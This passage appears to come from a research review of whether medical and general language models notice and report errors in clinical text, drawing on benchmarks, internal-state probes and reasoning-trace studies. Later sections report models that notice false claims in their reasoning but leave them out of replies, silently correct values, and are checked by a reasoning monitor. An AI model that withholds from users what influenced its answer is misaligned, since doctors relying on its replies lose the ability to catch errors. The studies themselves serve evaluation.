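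Instruction-following is harder to separate from vigilance. MediPhi's refusals and LLaVA-Med's failure on ordinary questions look like general malfunctions, and Jeong and colleagues had already found that medical models lost far fewer comparisons when they only had to produce an option letter. But reporting a problem also depends partly on producing an appropriate reply. A model that always answers in a certain form may be unable to say that a question makes no sense, even if it has detected the problem internally. A hospital that wants errors reported would have the same problem whether the model failed to detect them or only failed to report them.

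Given this objection, we can't conclude that medical training generally makes models more gullible. Omar's results by group can't support that claim without matched pairs, and the existing matched pairs give mixed results. OpenBioLLM 70B is the best evidence of harm, but it is only one model, and it was tested on noticing that something was missing.

The objection gives much less support to the claim that medical training makes models more vigilant. If training on medical text reliably taught models to notice what is wrong, medical models should at least outperform general models of similar size when the false information is medical. MedGemma 27B showed no such advantage over Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6, and MedGemma 4B did far worse than Qwen3-VL 4B. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the general models' main weakness, either. *MedHallu* (2025) reports that general models given the relevant knowledge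 in the prompt can outperform medically fine-tuned ones at identifying false medical answers.

A better experiment would give MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B the same clinic notes to summarise, some with a planted error and some without. It would use the best prompt for each model, as Jeong and colleagues did, and count how often each model questioned the faulty notes and the sound ones. To show that it was better at telling them apart, MedGemma would need a higher d′ than Gemma 3, because a model can raise its hit rate just by questioning more notes.

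## Do specialised models find errors when asked to look?

Some specialised models tell faulty text from sound text better than similar general models when asked to look for errors, but the advantage is usually small. The clearest gain is in neuroscience, where further training on research papers helped a model tell real results from altered ones. In medicine, general models now get the best results.

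### Why the request makes the test easier

Asking a model to look for errors tells it much of what a vigilant reader would have to work out alone. In *MEDEC*, a benchmark of clinical notes, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) tell the model that the text is either correct or contains one error. They ask it to check every sentence and specify that an error would concern the diagnosis, cause, treatment or management. The prompt therefore indicates that an error is likely, what kind to expect, and that the model should point it out. A doctor who asks for a summary of the note with an HbA1c of 71% gives the model none of this information.

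Asking a model to look for errors can also make it flag too many notes. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) gave this prompt to Qwen3 32B, a general model, which then flagged 76% of the error-free notes in one part of MEDEC. On a test containing only faulty notes, the same model would have seemed very good at spotting errors.

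Failing a prompted test is more informative than passing one, because a model that can't find an error when asked probably won't find it while doing something else.

### MEDEC and its two doctors

MEDEC contains 3,848 clinical texts, and 54% of them have one planted error. Most come from MedQA exam questions, with either the right answer or a wrong one written into the case. The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students planted errors in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

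In one short exam-based text, a patient with high activity of the enzyme phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase is diagnosed with homocystinuria, when the right diagnosis is gout. A reader can catch this error only by answering the original exam question, so this part of MEDEC is still partly an exam. By contrast, a reader can reject an HbA1c of 71% without knowing the true value.

Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 test notes. Myles and colleagues later tested newer models on the full test set, first with the standard prompt and then with one that a program had improved. The program tested a prompt on training notes, used a language model to analyse the mistakes, and revised the prompt accordingly. The table shows how often each doctor or model correctly judged whether a note contained an error.

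| Reader | Exam-based notes | Hospital notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, standard prompt | 60.2% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, improved prompt | 70.0% | 67.1% | 69.0% |

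With the improved prompt, GPT-5 matched the better doctor on the exam-based notes but still scored below both doctors on the hospital notes. The hospital notes are the better test, since models may have seen the exam questions during training.

The improved prompt included a few medical examples and instructions to be conservative and accept reasonable variations in practice. With it, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B flagged far fewer sound notes but missed slightly more errors. Ben Abacha and colleagues had seen the same tendency to flag sound notes in o1-preview, an older general model, which caught more errors than either doctor but was less accurate overall. Much of the gap between models and doctors on MEDEC therefore seems to come from false alarms, and better instructions can remove some of them without medical training.

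More recent models do better still, at least on exam-based texts. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) had AI agents search large collections of documents, including one of short clinical texts. About a tenth of these texts came from MEDEC and the rest from similar exam questions. In one run, 3.8% of the texts contained an error. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the texts among copies of a smaller model, which found 96.7% of the errors. Only 50.6% of the flags were correct, partly because Opus had told the smaller models to expect errors in about half the texts.

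Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of only about 4% and a d′ of about 3.6. Half the flags were still wrong because errors were rare. The score may be inflated because the questions are public and Zhang and colleagues kept only texts whose inserted sentence named a diagnosis, a cause or an organism.

### Specialised and general models on the same notes

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested ten general and five medical models on MEDEC's exam-based notes and three similar sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. They used pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models judged each note separately, and they counted how often a model got both right. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right 25% of the time.

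Thirteen of the 15 models scored below 25%. The table compares each medical model with a general one and adds a d′ calculated from the average rates.

| General → medical model | Both notes right | Faulty notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | 10.2% → 23.1% | 85.2% → 61.2% | 79.0% → 44.0% | 0.24 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 4.6% → 15.0% | 94.2% → 66.5% | 92.8% → 61.4% | 0.11 → 0.14 |
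| Llama 3.1 8B → UltraMedical 8B | 14.6% → 20.0% | 70.9% → 43.4% | 65.5% → 35.0% | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → UltraMedical 70B | 20.0% → 25.7% | 63.6% → 47.0% | 48.6% → 26.5% | 0.38 → 0.55 |
| Phi-4-mini → MediPhi 4B | 12.7% → 10.7% | 86.1% → 87.4% | 81.6% → 84.6% | 0.18 → 0.13 |

The medical model did better in four of the five comparisons, the most favourable result for medical training on any of these error-detection tests. But only the two MedGemma comparisons are matched pairs. The UltraMedical models came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, and MediPhi came from an earlier Phi model.

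The improvement is also smaller than it looks in the first column. MedGemma 27B got both notes in a pair right more than twice as often as Gemma 3 27B, but mainly because Gemma flagged nearly everything. A model that flags every note never gets both right, so flagging fewer notes raises the score a lot. Even the best of these models was poor at telling faulty notes from sound ones, and the d′ figures suggest that MedGemma was only slightly better at it than Gemma. Those figures are rough because they come from rates averaged over several languages and prompts.

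The models often picked out the right sentence. Each pair of MEDEC notes has one note with a planted error and one without. When a model wrongly flagged both, it quoted the planted error from the faulty note 69% of the time, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. But it often also quoted the corresponding correct sentence from the sound note. The planted sentence usually gives the diagnosis or treatment, which is an obvious place to check for errors, so finding it doesn't take much medical judgement.

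Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a small general model, on the MEDEC pairs. It got both notes in a pair right 42.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for UltraMedical 70B, the best of the other 15 models. Choosing a stronger general model made more difference than medical training did.

### Detecting false answers by style or evidence

*MedHallu*, by Pandit and colleagues, tests error detection in answers instead of notes. The researchers took questions based on published medical research, had a language model write false answers, and asked other models whether each answer was true or false. They reported F1, which combines the share of false answers caught with the share of flags that were correct.

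Without extra information, the general models averaged an F1 of about 53 out of 100 and the medical models about 52. When the prompt included the relevant research passage, the averages rose to 78 and 66. Among the medical models, Med42 8B rose from 42 to 80, while OpenBioLLM 8B fell from 48 to 42. The general and medical models are not matched pairs, and a model that can't use a passage in its prompt may just have become worse at following instructions. Still, the results give no sign that medical training made models better at spotting false answers.

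Two features of MedHallu can make detection look easier than it is. First, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDFABRIC* that people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones, so a detector can succeed by recognising machine-written style. A simple program using only surface features of the text could tell true answers from false ones with 80% to 88% accuracy. Second, a detector that receives the exact passage containing the evidence only has to compare two texts, whereas in practice someone has to find the evidence first and may find the wrong passage.

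Kwok and colleagues removed the difference in style by having GPT-4o rewrite the true answers, then change one detail in each to make a false version. For example, one true answer about trauma patients says that mortality was higher in people "with" head injuries, and the false version says "without". The program that used surface features then scored between 31% and 56%, about the same as guessing.

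The researchers then tested detectors on the new answers without giving them the evidence. They scored the detectors by macro F1, which averages the F1 for true and false answers. Guessing scores about 50, and giving the same verdict every time scores 33.3.

| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general) | 60.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (general) | 57.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B (general, trained to reason) | 51.6 |
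| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 34.3 |
| DeBERTa, trained to detect false answers | 33.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B scored between 68 and 91 when given the correct passage. When the passage was deliberately wrong, they did worse than with no passage, scoring as low as 35. A detector that relies on whatever evidence it is given can therefore do worse than it would with none if the search returns the wrong passage.

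Kwok and colleagues infer from BioMistral's low score that medical training doesn't help, but the score is weak evidence because they did not test its base model, Mistral 7B. The score, 34.3, also suggests that BioMistral gave almost the same verdict every time, which looks more like a malfunction than a lack of medical knowledge.

MedFabric is also a harsh test of vigilance, because the researchers kept only false answers that had fooled a language model. Experts can't spot many of the changes from their knowledge alone, since both versions are plausible and a reader would need the original study to know which is right. In one pair, the versions differ on whether a heart scan threshold was 60 or 50 units. Missing such a change is like missing an HbA1c recorded as 7.1% that should have been 9.1%. Three annotators with biomedical training scored only 53.3, even when given a passage retrieved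 by a search.

### A general model against three radiologists

A general model has done much better on errors that a careful reader can find within the text. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) covers 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of them. The errors included confusing left with right, writing centimetres instead of millimetres, and describing a clear fracture line but concluding that there was no definite fracture.

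In a comparison on 300 faulty reports, Qwen3 identified and correctly classified 320 of 335 errors. Radiologists with ten, six and three years' experience did so for 223, 178 and 152 errors respectively. Qwen3 took about six seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute.

The comparison favoured Qwen3 in some ways. Every report contained an error, so false alarms did not count. A radiologist who noticed an error but misclassified it among the five categories got no credit. The radiologists also worked without the scans, which they would normally have.

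Across all 95,582 reports, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty ones, and 90% of its flags were correct, so false alarms were not a major problem. It did almost as well at a second hospital. These results are unusually strong for naturally occurring errors. One reason for caution is that Qwen3 matched the two senior radiologists' final verdicts more closely, with an F1 of 94%, than the radiologists had matched each other before settling their differences. Their initial agreement on which reports were faulty was 79% on a measure equivalent to F1.

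Wang and colleagues did not test a medical model, so their study can't show whether specialised training would have helped. It does show that a general model can find many errors in medical text without it. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two older general models on radiology reports without giving them worked examples, and these models did worse. Some developers have instead trained models specifically on planted radiology errors.

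Qwen3 was weakest on contradictions between a report's description and its conclusion, where only 75% of its flags were correct. Finding these contradictions is closer to the difficult part of clinical judgement, because the reader has to decide whether two statements can both be true. Spotting "left" where the rest of the report has "right" depends more on attention than on expertise.

### Surprise as an error signal

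The best evidence for specialised training comes from BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark presented in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each item pairs a published abstract (the summary at the start of a research paper) with a version in which someone has changed the result but kept the text coherent. The person or model taking the test has to choose the real one.

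The researchers did not ask the models for a verdict. They measured how surprising each model found each abstract, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(word | preceding text)]

Here n is the number of words. The sum is the same loss that developers reduce in continued pretraining, so perplexity measures the average loss per word. The model's choice is the abstract with the lower perplexity.

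A short example pair is "Lesions of the hippocampus impaired spatial memory" and the same sentence with "improved" instead of "impaired". The hippocampus is a brain region involved in memory, so damage to it usually makes spatial memory worse. Suppose a model gives the two words these invented probabilities.

| Word | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.5 |
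| the | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| hippocampus | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| impaired / improved | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| spatial | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of −log p | 13.12 | 16.34 |
| Sum divided by 7 | 1.87 | 2.33 |
| Perplexity | 6.5 | 10.3 |

The original has the lower perplexity, so the model's choice is correct. The first four words contribute equally to both sums, so the difference comes from "improved" and from the slightly lower probability of the word after it.

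General models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for human neuroscience experts. The models did much worse when the researchers removed the background and methods and left only the sentences that differed. This suggests that the models were using the rest of the abstract to judge whether the result fitted.

Luo and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B further on neuroscience papers, and its accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The gain is modest, but it comes from comparing the same model before and after training, and style is unlikely to explain it because the two abstracts in each pair are nearly identical. The training made real results less surprising relative to altered ones, as it should if it taught the model what to expect in its field.

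Using perplexity to infer a model's choice also avoids a problem with asking directly, which is that the order of the answers can affect the choice. Kwok and colleagues showed two Qwen3 models both versions of a MedFabric answer and asked which was false. When the order was swapped, the models chose the same answer only about half the time. In BrainBench, models trained to chat or follow instructions did worse than the versions without that training. Medical models that doctors can talk to have usually had such training too.

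BrainBench is easier than clinical work because it provides two versions of each abstract to compare. Much of what makes an abstract surprising to a model, such as a rare method or an unusual turn of phrase, appears in both versions and so doesn't affect the comparison. A hospital has only one version of each note. It would have to flag notes above a chosen level of perplexity, which could also flag notes with rare but true findings.

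### Vulnerable code and its repaired twin

A similar comparison is possible in software, because fixing a security flaw produces two nearly identical pieces of code, one vulnerable and one safe. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to test models they had trained to detect vulnerable code. As in Zhang and Beheshti's experiment, the models judged each piece separately.

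The specialised detectors judged both pieces of code correctly in only a few percent of pairs. They usually called both safe. GPT-4, a general model, got about 13% of pairs right when asked to reason step by step, which is still worse than random guessing. One specialised detector had an F1 of 68 on an older collection of code but only 3 on the researchers' new one, which had more accurate labels and fewer duplicates. The high score on the older collection was therefore a poor guide to whether the detector could recognise a flaw.

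These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models can do with code. They matter here because the detectors, despite training on thousands of labelled examples of vulnerable code, had apparently learned more about what such code tends to look like than about what makes it vulnerable.

### When knowledge helps, and whether the gain carries over

Domain knowledge should help most when an error conflicts with something that experts know and general models don't. BrainBench comes closest to this case, because a model has to know what usually happens in the brain to doubt an altered result. Domain knowledge helps less when the text contradicts itself, as in many of the radiology reports, and hardly at all when a model would need a particular study or the patient's own records to tell whether something is wrong. The first group of errors should shrink as general models learn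 more medicine. An HbA1c of 71% is probably no longer in it, because many public sources give the normal range.

None of these experiments tested the same models on the same errors both with and without asking them to look, so they don't show how much of any gain carries over to unprompted detection. The MedGemma results are a reason to doubt that all of it does. When asked to find errors, MedGemma 27B was better than Gemma 3 27B at telling faulty notes from sound ones, but it flagged fewer of the faulty ones (61% compared with 85%). If it also flags errors less readily when it isn't asked to, it could report fewer than Gemma while summarising notes.

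The gain on BrainBench may not carry over to summarising clinic notes either, because there a model would have to point out the problem itself. On BrainBench, the researchers calculated the model's perplexity on both abstracts and took the abstract with the lower perplexity as its answer.

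## When a model says nothing, did it fail to notice or fail to speak?

Models seem to fail both to notice errors and to mention the ones they notice. They often accept false claims that they reject when asked directly, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Their internal activity also contains some information about false premises that doesn't appear in their replies. But this information is patchy, and even when researchers can detect it, it may not affect what the model does.

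Failing to notice an error and failing to report it need different remedies. Suppose a model summarises the clinic note and repeats the HbA1c of 71%. If nothing inside the model distinguishes 71% from 7.1%, telling it to report errors will mostly produce more queries about correct notes. The model needs better training, or a separate program that checks values against a plausible range. If the model does detect the conflict, its developers can change its instructions or rewards so that it reports more of what it detects. They can also measure the signal directly, much as the BrainBench researchers did with perplexity.

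### Asking about a claim and assuming it

One way to test whether a model lacks knowledge is to present the same claim in two ways. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this in *Diagnosing our datasets* with 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that chelation therapy (a treatment for metal poisoning) treats cancer. They asked directly whether there was any evidence for the claim, and they also asked how chelation therapy treats cancer, which assumes that it does.

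Four general models rejected the false claims in 85% of their answers to direct questions, but in only 54% when the question assumed the claim was true. The share of answers that supported the claims rose from 10% to 31%. Models with medical training supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% when the question assumed they were true. The wording affected these models less, partly because they already supported more false claims when asked directly.

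The experiment was small. Four models and 12 claims make 48 answers of each kind, so the fall from 85% to 54% amounts to about 15 answers. The models are also old. Still, the general models could clearly reject many of the claims that they let through. They may not have noticed the false assumption, just as a radiologist who knows what a breast mass looks like can miss one while searching for nodules.

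Giving good medical answers doesn't seem to guarantee that a model corrects false assumptions either. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 585 patient questions with false assumptions. In one, a child asks what to expect after the patient's companions told her that advanced lymphoma gets no treatment. A model described palliative care without mentioning that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting 27% of the assumptions. GPT-4-Turbo corrected 15%, although cancer doctors had rated its answers to real patients' questions above Gemini's. The researchers deliberately kept questions that models got wrong, so these rates are lower than they would be for ordinary questions.

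### Hammers, poisons and invented drugs

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how much absurdity models accept when it comes in the form of clinical evidence. Their test, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo. Each question comes with reports of about two randomised trials on average, and experts had already established what the trials showed. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four things:

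- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for something else
- an everyday object
- a poison or illegal drug

Everything else stayed the same. In one altered trial, 7% of children with ear infections were still in pain 48 hours after starting treatment with "hammer", compared with 25% on placebo.

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to classify the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they gave much the same answers for both. Telling them to answer as an experienced clinician made no difference.

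Telling the models to be sceptical helped a little. Even then, no model's average rate of choosing "uncertain" was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as insensitive as models with 7 or 8 billion.

HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, a medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5 7B, was no more sensitive to the substitutions than its base model. Mo and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning may even weaken a model's everyday knowledge. In their examples from the ear infection trial, HuatuoGPT-o1 concluded that hammer was clearly better. Qwen2.5 wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently identifying the drug the trial had really tested, but it too concluded that hammer relieved more pain.

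In the other example, "liver transplantation" had replaced plasma exchange, a treatment that filters the blood. HuatuoGPT-o1 accepted the change. Qwen2.5 again named the original treatment and this time answered "uncertain", but its reason was wrong because it denied that the trial had compared the treatment with a sham procedure. Two selected examples are weak evidence that medical training does harm, but the overall result gives no sign that it helped.

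### Awareness in the written reasoning

Mo and colleagues couldn't tell from the final answers whether the models had noticed anything odd, so they also examined the reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the traces into three levels of awareness. Its labels were right for 90% of a sample of 70 traces that people had also labelled.

Explicit awareness means the model recognises the problem and says so. One model wrote that cocaine would never be part of HIV treatment and questioned whether the article was reliable. With implicit awareness, the model reacts to the oddity but tries to make sense of it, as when one model suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. At the lowest level, the model shows no sign of awareness. Given a trial of "ladder", one model planned to subtract the percentage in the standard group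 from the percentage in the ladder group.

Explicit awareness was uncommon even without the trial reports, and it almost disappeared when the models could read them. Implicit awareness of everyday objects often exceeded 80% without the reports but fell sharply with them. For poisons, up to 80% of outputs based on the reports showed no awareness or hesitation.

The implicit cases resemble the "knowledge shields" that Feltovich saw in cardiologists. Something about the SIM card affected the model's reasoning, so the model didn't entirely fail to notice it. But once the model reinterprets the SIM card as a medical material, it has no problem left to report. Encouraging the model to report problems may not help unless it also becomes less likely to explain them away.

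Some replies corrected the problem without mentioning it. When GPT-5-mini was asked to compare mustard gas with a short course of HIV drugs, without any trial reports, it recommended a longer course of one of those drugs, zidovudine, and never mentioned mustard gas. This is the same kind of correction as changing an HbA1c of 71% to 7.1% without telling the doctor.

Mo and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for implausible or dangerous claims, then gave its warnings to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B along with the trial reports. The two models mentioned the problem more often and became slightly less certain, but they still tended to follow the evidence. This suggests that helping models notice problems would not be enough on its own. In an earlier experiment they cite, models likewise complied with illogical requests about drugs even though they knew that the two names involved meant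 the same drug.

### How "toaster" became a treatment

A reasoning trace may leave out things that affect the answer, so researchers also look at a model's internal states. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each word it reads. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

p(treatment) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

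Here h is the internal state, and the weights w and the constant b come from training the probe on labelled examples. The probability is about 5% when w·h + b is −3 and about 95% when it is 3.

Mo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish everyday objects from treatments using the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B. They trained it on 50 of each, with each word or phrase presented on its own, and it classified 95% of new terms correctly. They then applied the probe to each mention of "toaster" in trial evidence where that word had replaced the real treatment. The model represented "toaster" as an object at first, but consistently as a treatment after about six mentions. It didn't fully make this change when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical surroundings alone can't explain the change.

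They conclude that the trial evidence quickly overrides what the model knows about toasters. If so, the model almost notices the conflict, then loses it as it reads on. But the probe may instead be detecting the role a word plays in the text. A careful reader would also keep track of "toaster" as the name of the treatment being tested, while thinking the report was absurd. The probe can't distinguish this reader from one who has forgotten what a toaster is. The study also covers only one word in one model, so the same change may not occur with an HbA1c of 71%.

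### Reading false premises from inside a model

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used probes on a larger scale, testing five general models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half the questions rested on a false assumption. Wagner used the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, to measure how well different signals separated these questions from sound ones.

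The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for detecting false assumptions, scoring 0.49 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the question was sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43, worse than guessing, for the fifth. Probes of their internal states did best, at 0.69 to 0.78. The internal states therefore contained somewhat more information about false assumptions than the models' direct answers did.

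The advantage is easy to exaggerate. In another dataset, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. The probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on it, but a program that looked only at which words appeared in each question scored 0.87. On the Reddit questions, the same sort of program scored only 0.59.

Wagner then tested whether the extra information could help a model point out false assumptions. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B never explicitly challenged one. Wagner next added an instruction to point out false assumptions, either to every question or only to the 35% that the probe rated most suspicious. The table adds a d′ calculated from the resulting rates.

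| Model and method | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every question | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check questions the probe selected | 42% | 14% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, told to check every question | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, told to check questions the probe selected | 41% | 16% | 0.77 |

The instruction alone mainly made the models more likely to object. They invented faults in sound questions, and one reply denied that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. With the probe, they caught fewer false assumptions but were much better at distinguishing them from sound ones. Many of their objections to false assumptions may still have given the wrong correction, since an automatic check could confirm only about half of Llama's corrections.

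Wagner trained the probe on questions that people had already labelled as sound or false, so some of its skill came from those labels rather than from knowledge the models were keeping to themselves. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a probe can read a property and whether the model uses it. Internal states also don't always add much. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to signals from the models' outputs raised the area under the curve for detecting errors by at most 0.06.

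Tests that score only replies can't show whether a silent model failed to notice a problem or failed to mention it, but they do show large differences between models. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on a user's own device made up answers to 69% of questions with false premises, while the rate for a Gemma model of similar size was 43 percentage points lower. BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions in medicine and four other fields, also shows large gaps between developers. Arena takes this as a sign that training choices matter, but training could affect either noticing or speaking. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of flawed requests for recommendations, identifies detection as the main bottleneck, because models that detected the flaw usually responded reasonably well. But a model that noticed the flaw and didn't mention it would presumably be scored as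 having missed it.

### Influence that replies leave out

Many models now write long reasoning that the user may never see, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the reply. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, September 2026) did this with 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, the test that adds a false sentence to exam-type questions. The study compared false sentences that gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option with ones that simply asserted that the wrong option was correct.

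The table shows results for two open models, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, and for GPT-5.4. The figures on mentions come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Replies that didn't mention the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
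| Replies that didn't mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their replies mentioned it less. In the two models whose reasoning is visible, the reasoning mentioned the false sentence much more often than the replies did, omitting it in only 2% to 19% of cases. So the models had usually noticed the sentence, even though their replies didn't show it.

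A model can mention a false sentence without doubting it. Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any restatement of the invented evidence as disclosure, even when the reasoning accepted the claim and built on it. Their figures therefore measure how often a reply leaves out evidence that influenced it, not how often the model noticed that the evidence was false.

When a reply didn't mention the false claim, how often the model had followed it also depended on the kind of sentence. The model had followed the bare assertion in 61% to 88% of these replies, but the invented evidence in only 2% to 15%. Ignoring the invented evidence without mentioning it is still risky, because a doctor reading the reply would not learn that the false claim was there, and it could mislead the next reader.

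*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. In 10,506 cases where 12 open models followed a misleading hint, the models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning 55% of the time and in both the reasoning and the reply 32% of the time. The reasoning-only share ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5 27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "expert" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short reply, so the true gap may be smaller.

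Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined where a false sentence in the question affects reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 such reasoning traces from R1-14B, all ending in the wrong answer. They cut each trace after every four sentences, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the false sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. If the model still tended towards the wrong answer, the influence must have come from the partial reasoning.

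In the typical trace, the wrong answer became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through when the false sentence contained invented evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. Invented evidence therefore seems to influence the reasoning from early on, while an assertion seems to act closer to the conclusion. The researchers had no comparable traces from questions without a false sentence, so some of the late rise may occur only because models normally settle on an answer late.

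If a model's reasoning reveals more than its reply, someone else could check the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for signs that something had improperly influenced an answer. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers by reading the reasoning, and wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases. From replies alone, it caught at most 32% of any model's misled answers. The 78% is probably optimistic because they wrote the guidance using the same data. Without guidance, it caught 46% from the reasoning. Hospitals that use GPT-5.4 and similar models can't easily use this method, because the developers withhold the full reasoning.

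### Is it wrong to follow the evidence?

People often give a model documents to rely on because its own knowledge may be wrong or out of date. Developers also use supplied documents to stop models from inventing facts. A new trial can overturn what doctors believed, and many real drug names sound as strange as "blirbex". When Linzmayer and Elhadad added a true sentence instead of a false one, all three models chose the correct option more than 88% of the time. R1-14B had done so only 47% of the time without an added sentence, so a model trained to distrust whatever it is given would give up a large gain in accuracy.

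This defence works well against part of MedCounterFact. The questions ask what the trials show, and "higher" is a fair answer about the hammer trial as written. "Uncertain" is hardly better, because the problem is the word "hammer", not the strength of the result. The low awareness in the models' reasoning is stronger evidence of a fault, since a model could have mentioned the hammer and still given the same answer.

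For the same reason, a model can be faithful to a document and still point out its errors. A good summary of the clinic note would give the HbA1c as 71%, as written, and add that the value is impossible. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know how models should treat every doubtful piece of evidence. Hammers and mustard gas are easy cases, but a trial of a familiar drug for an unfamiliar disease is harder, because old drugs sometimes turn out to have new uses.

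Models already discount some of what they read, but they seem to go largely by who is speaking, even though the patient may be the one who remembers that the result was 7.1%. In the original MedMisBench experiment, a bare assertion of the wrong answer raised GPT-5.4's choice of that answer by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, 53 when it had no particular source, and only 4 when it came from the patient.

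## Can models learn vigilance from examples of errors?

Models often fail to object to errors they could recognise, so some developers train them on examples of errors paired with the objections they should raise. A few hundred examples can make a model object much more often. Part of the improvement is only a greater readiness to object, and a model trained mainly on faulty examples also starts objecting to examples without errors. Few experiments test whether the training helps with kinds of error that were not in the examples.

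### How the examples are made

Developers start with text they believe is sound, plant an error of a known type, and add the reply they want. The clinic note could supply this pair:

| Note given to the model | Desired reply |
|---|---|
| HbA1c 7.1% | A summary that gives the value as 7.1% |
| HbA1c 71% | A summary that adds: "An HbA1c of 71% is not possible. Is it 7.1%, or 71 mmol/mol?" |

The model then learns to imitate the replies through supervised fine-tuning. The two notes differ only by a decimal point, so the model can get both replies right only if its reply depends on the value. If the training set contained only faulty notes, the model could do just as well by always objecting.

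People, programs or other models can plant the errors in these examples. Clinically trained annotators planted the errors in the MEDEC benchmark. In one case, shown in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a patient has a double apical impulse (a double beat felt over the heart), and the annotators changed the diagnosis from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy to aortic stenosis. Programs cost less than annotators, but the errors they make are cruder. In *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a program made faulty radiology reports by randomly swapping, adding or leaving out words.

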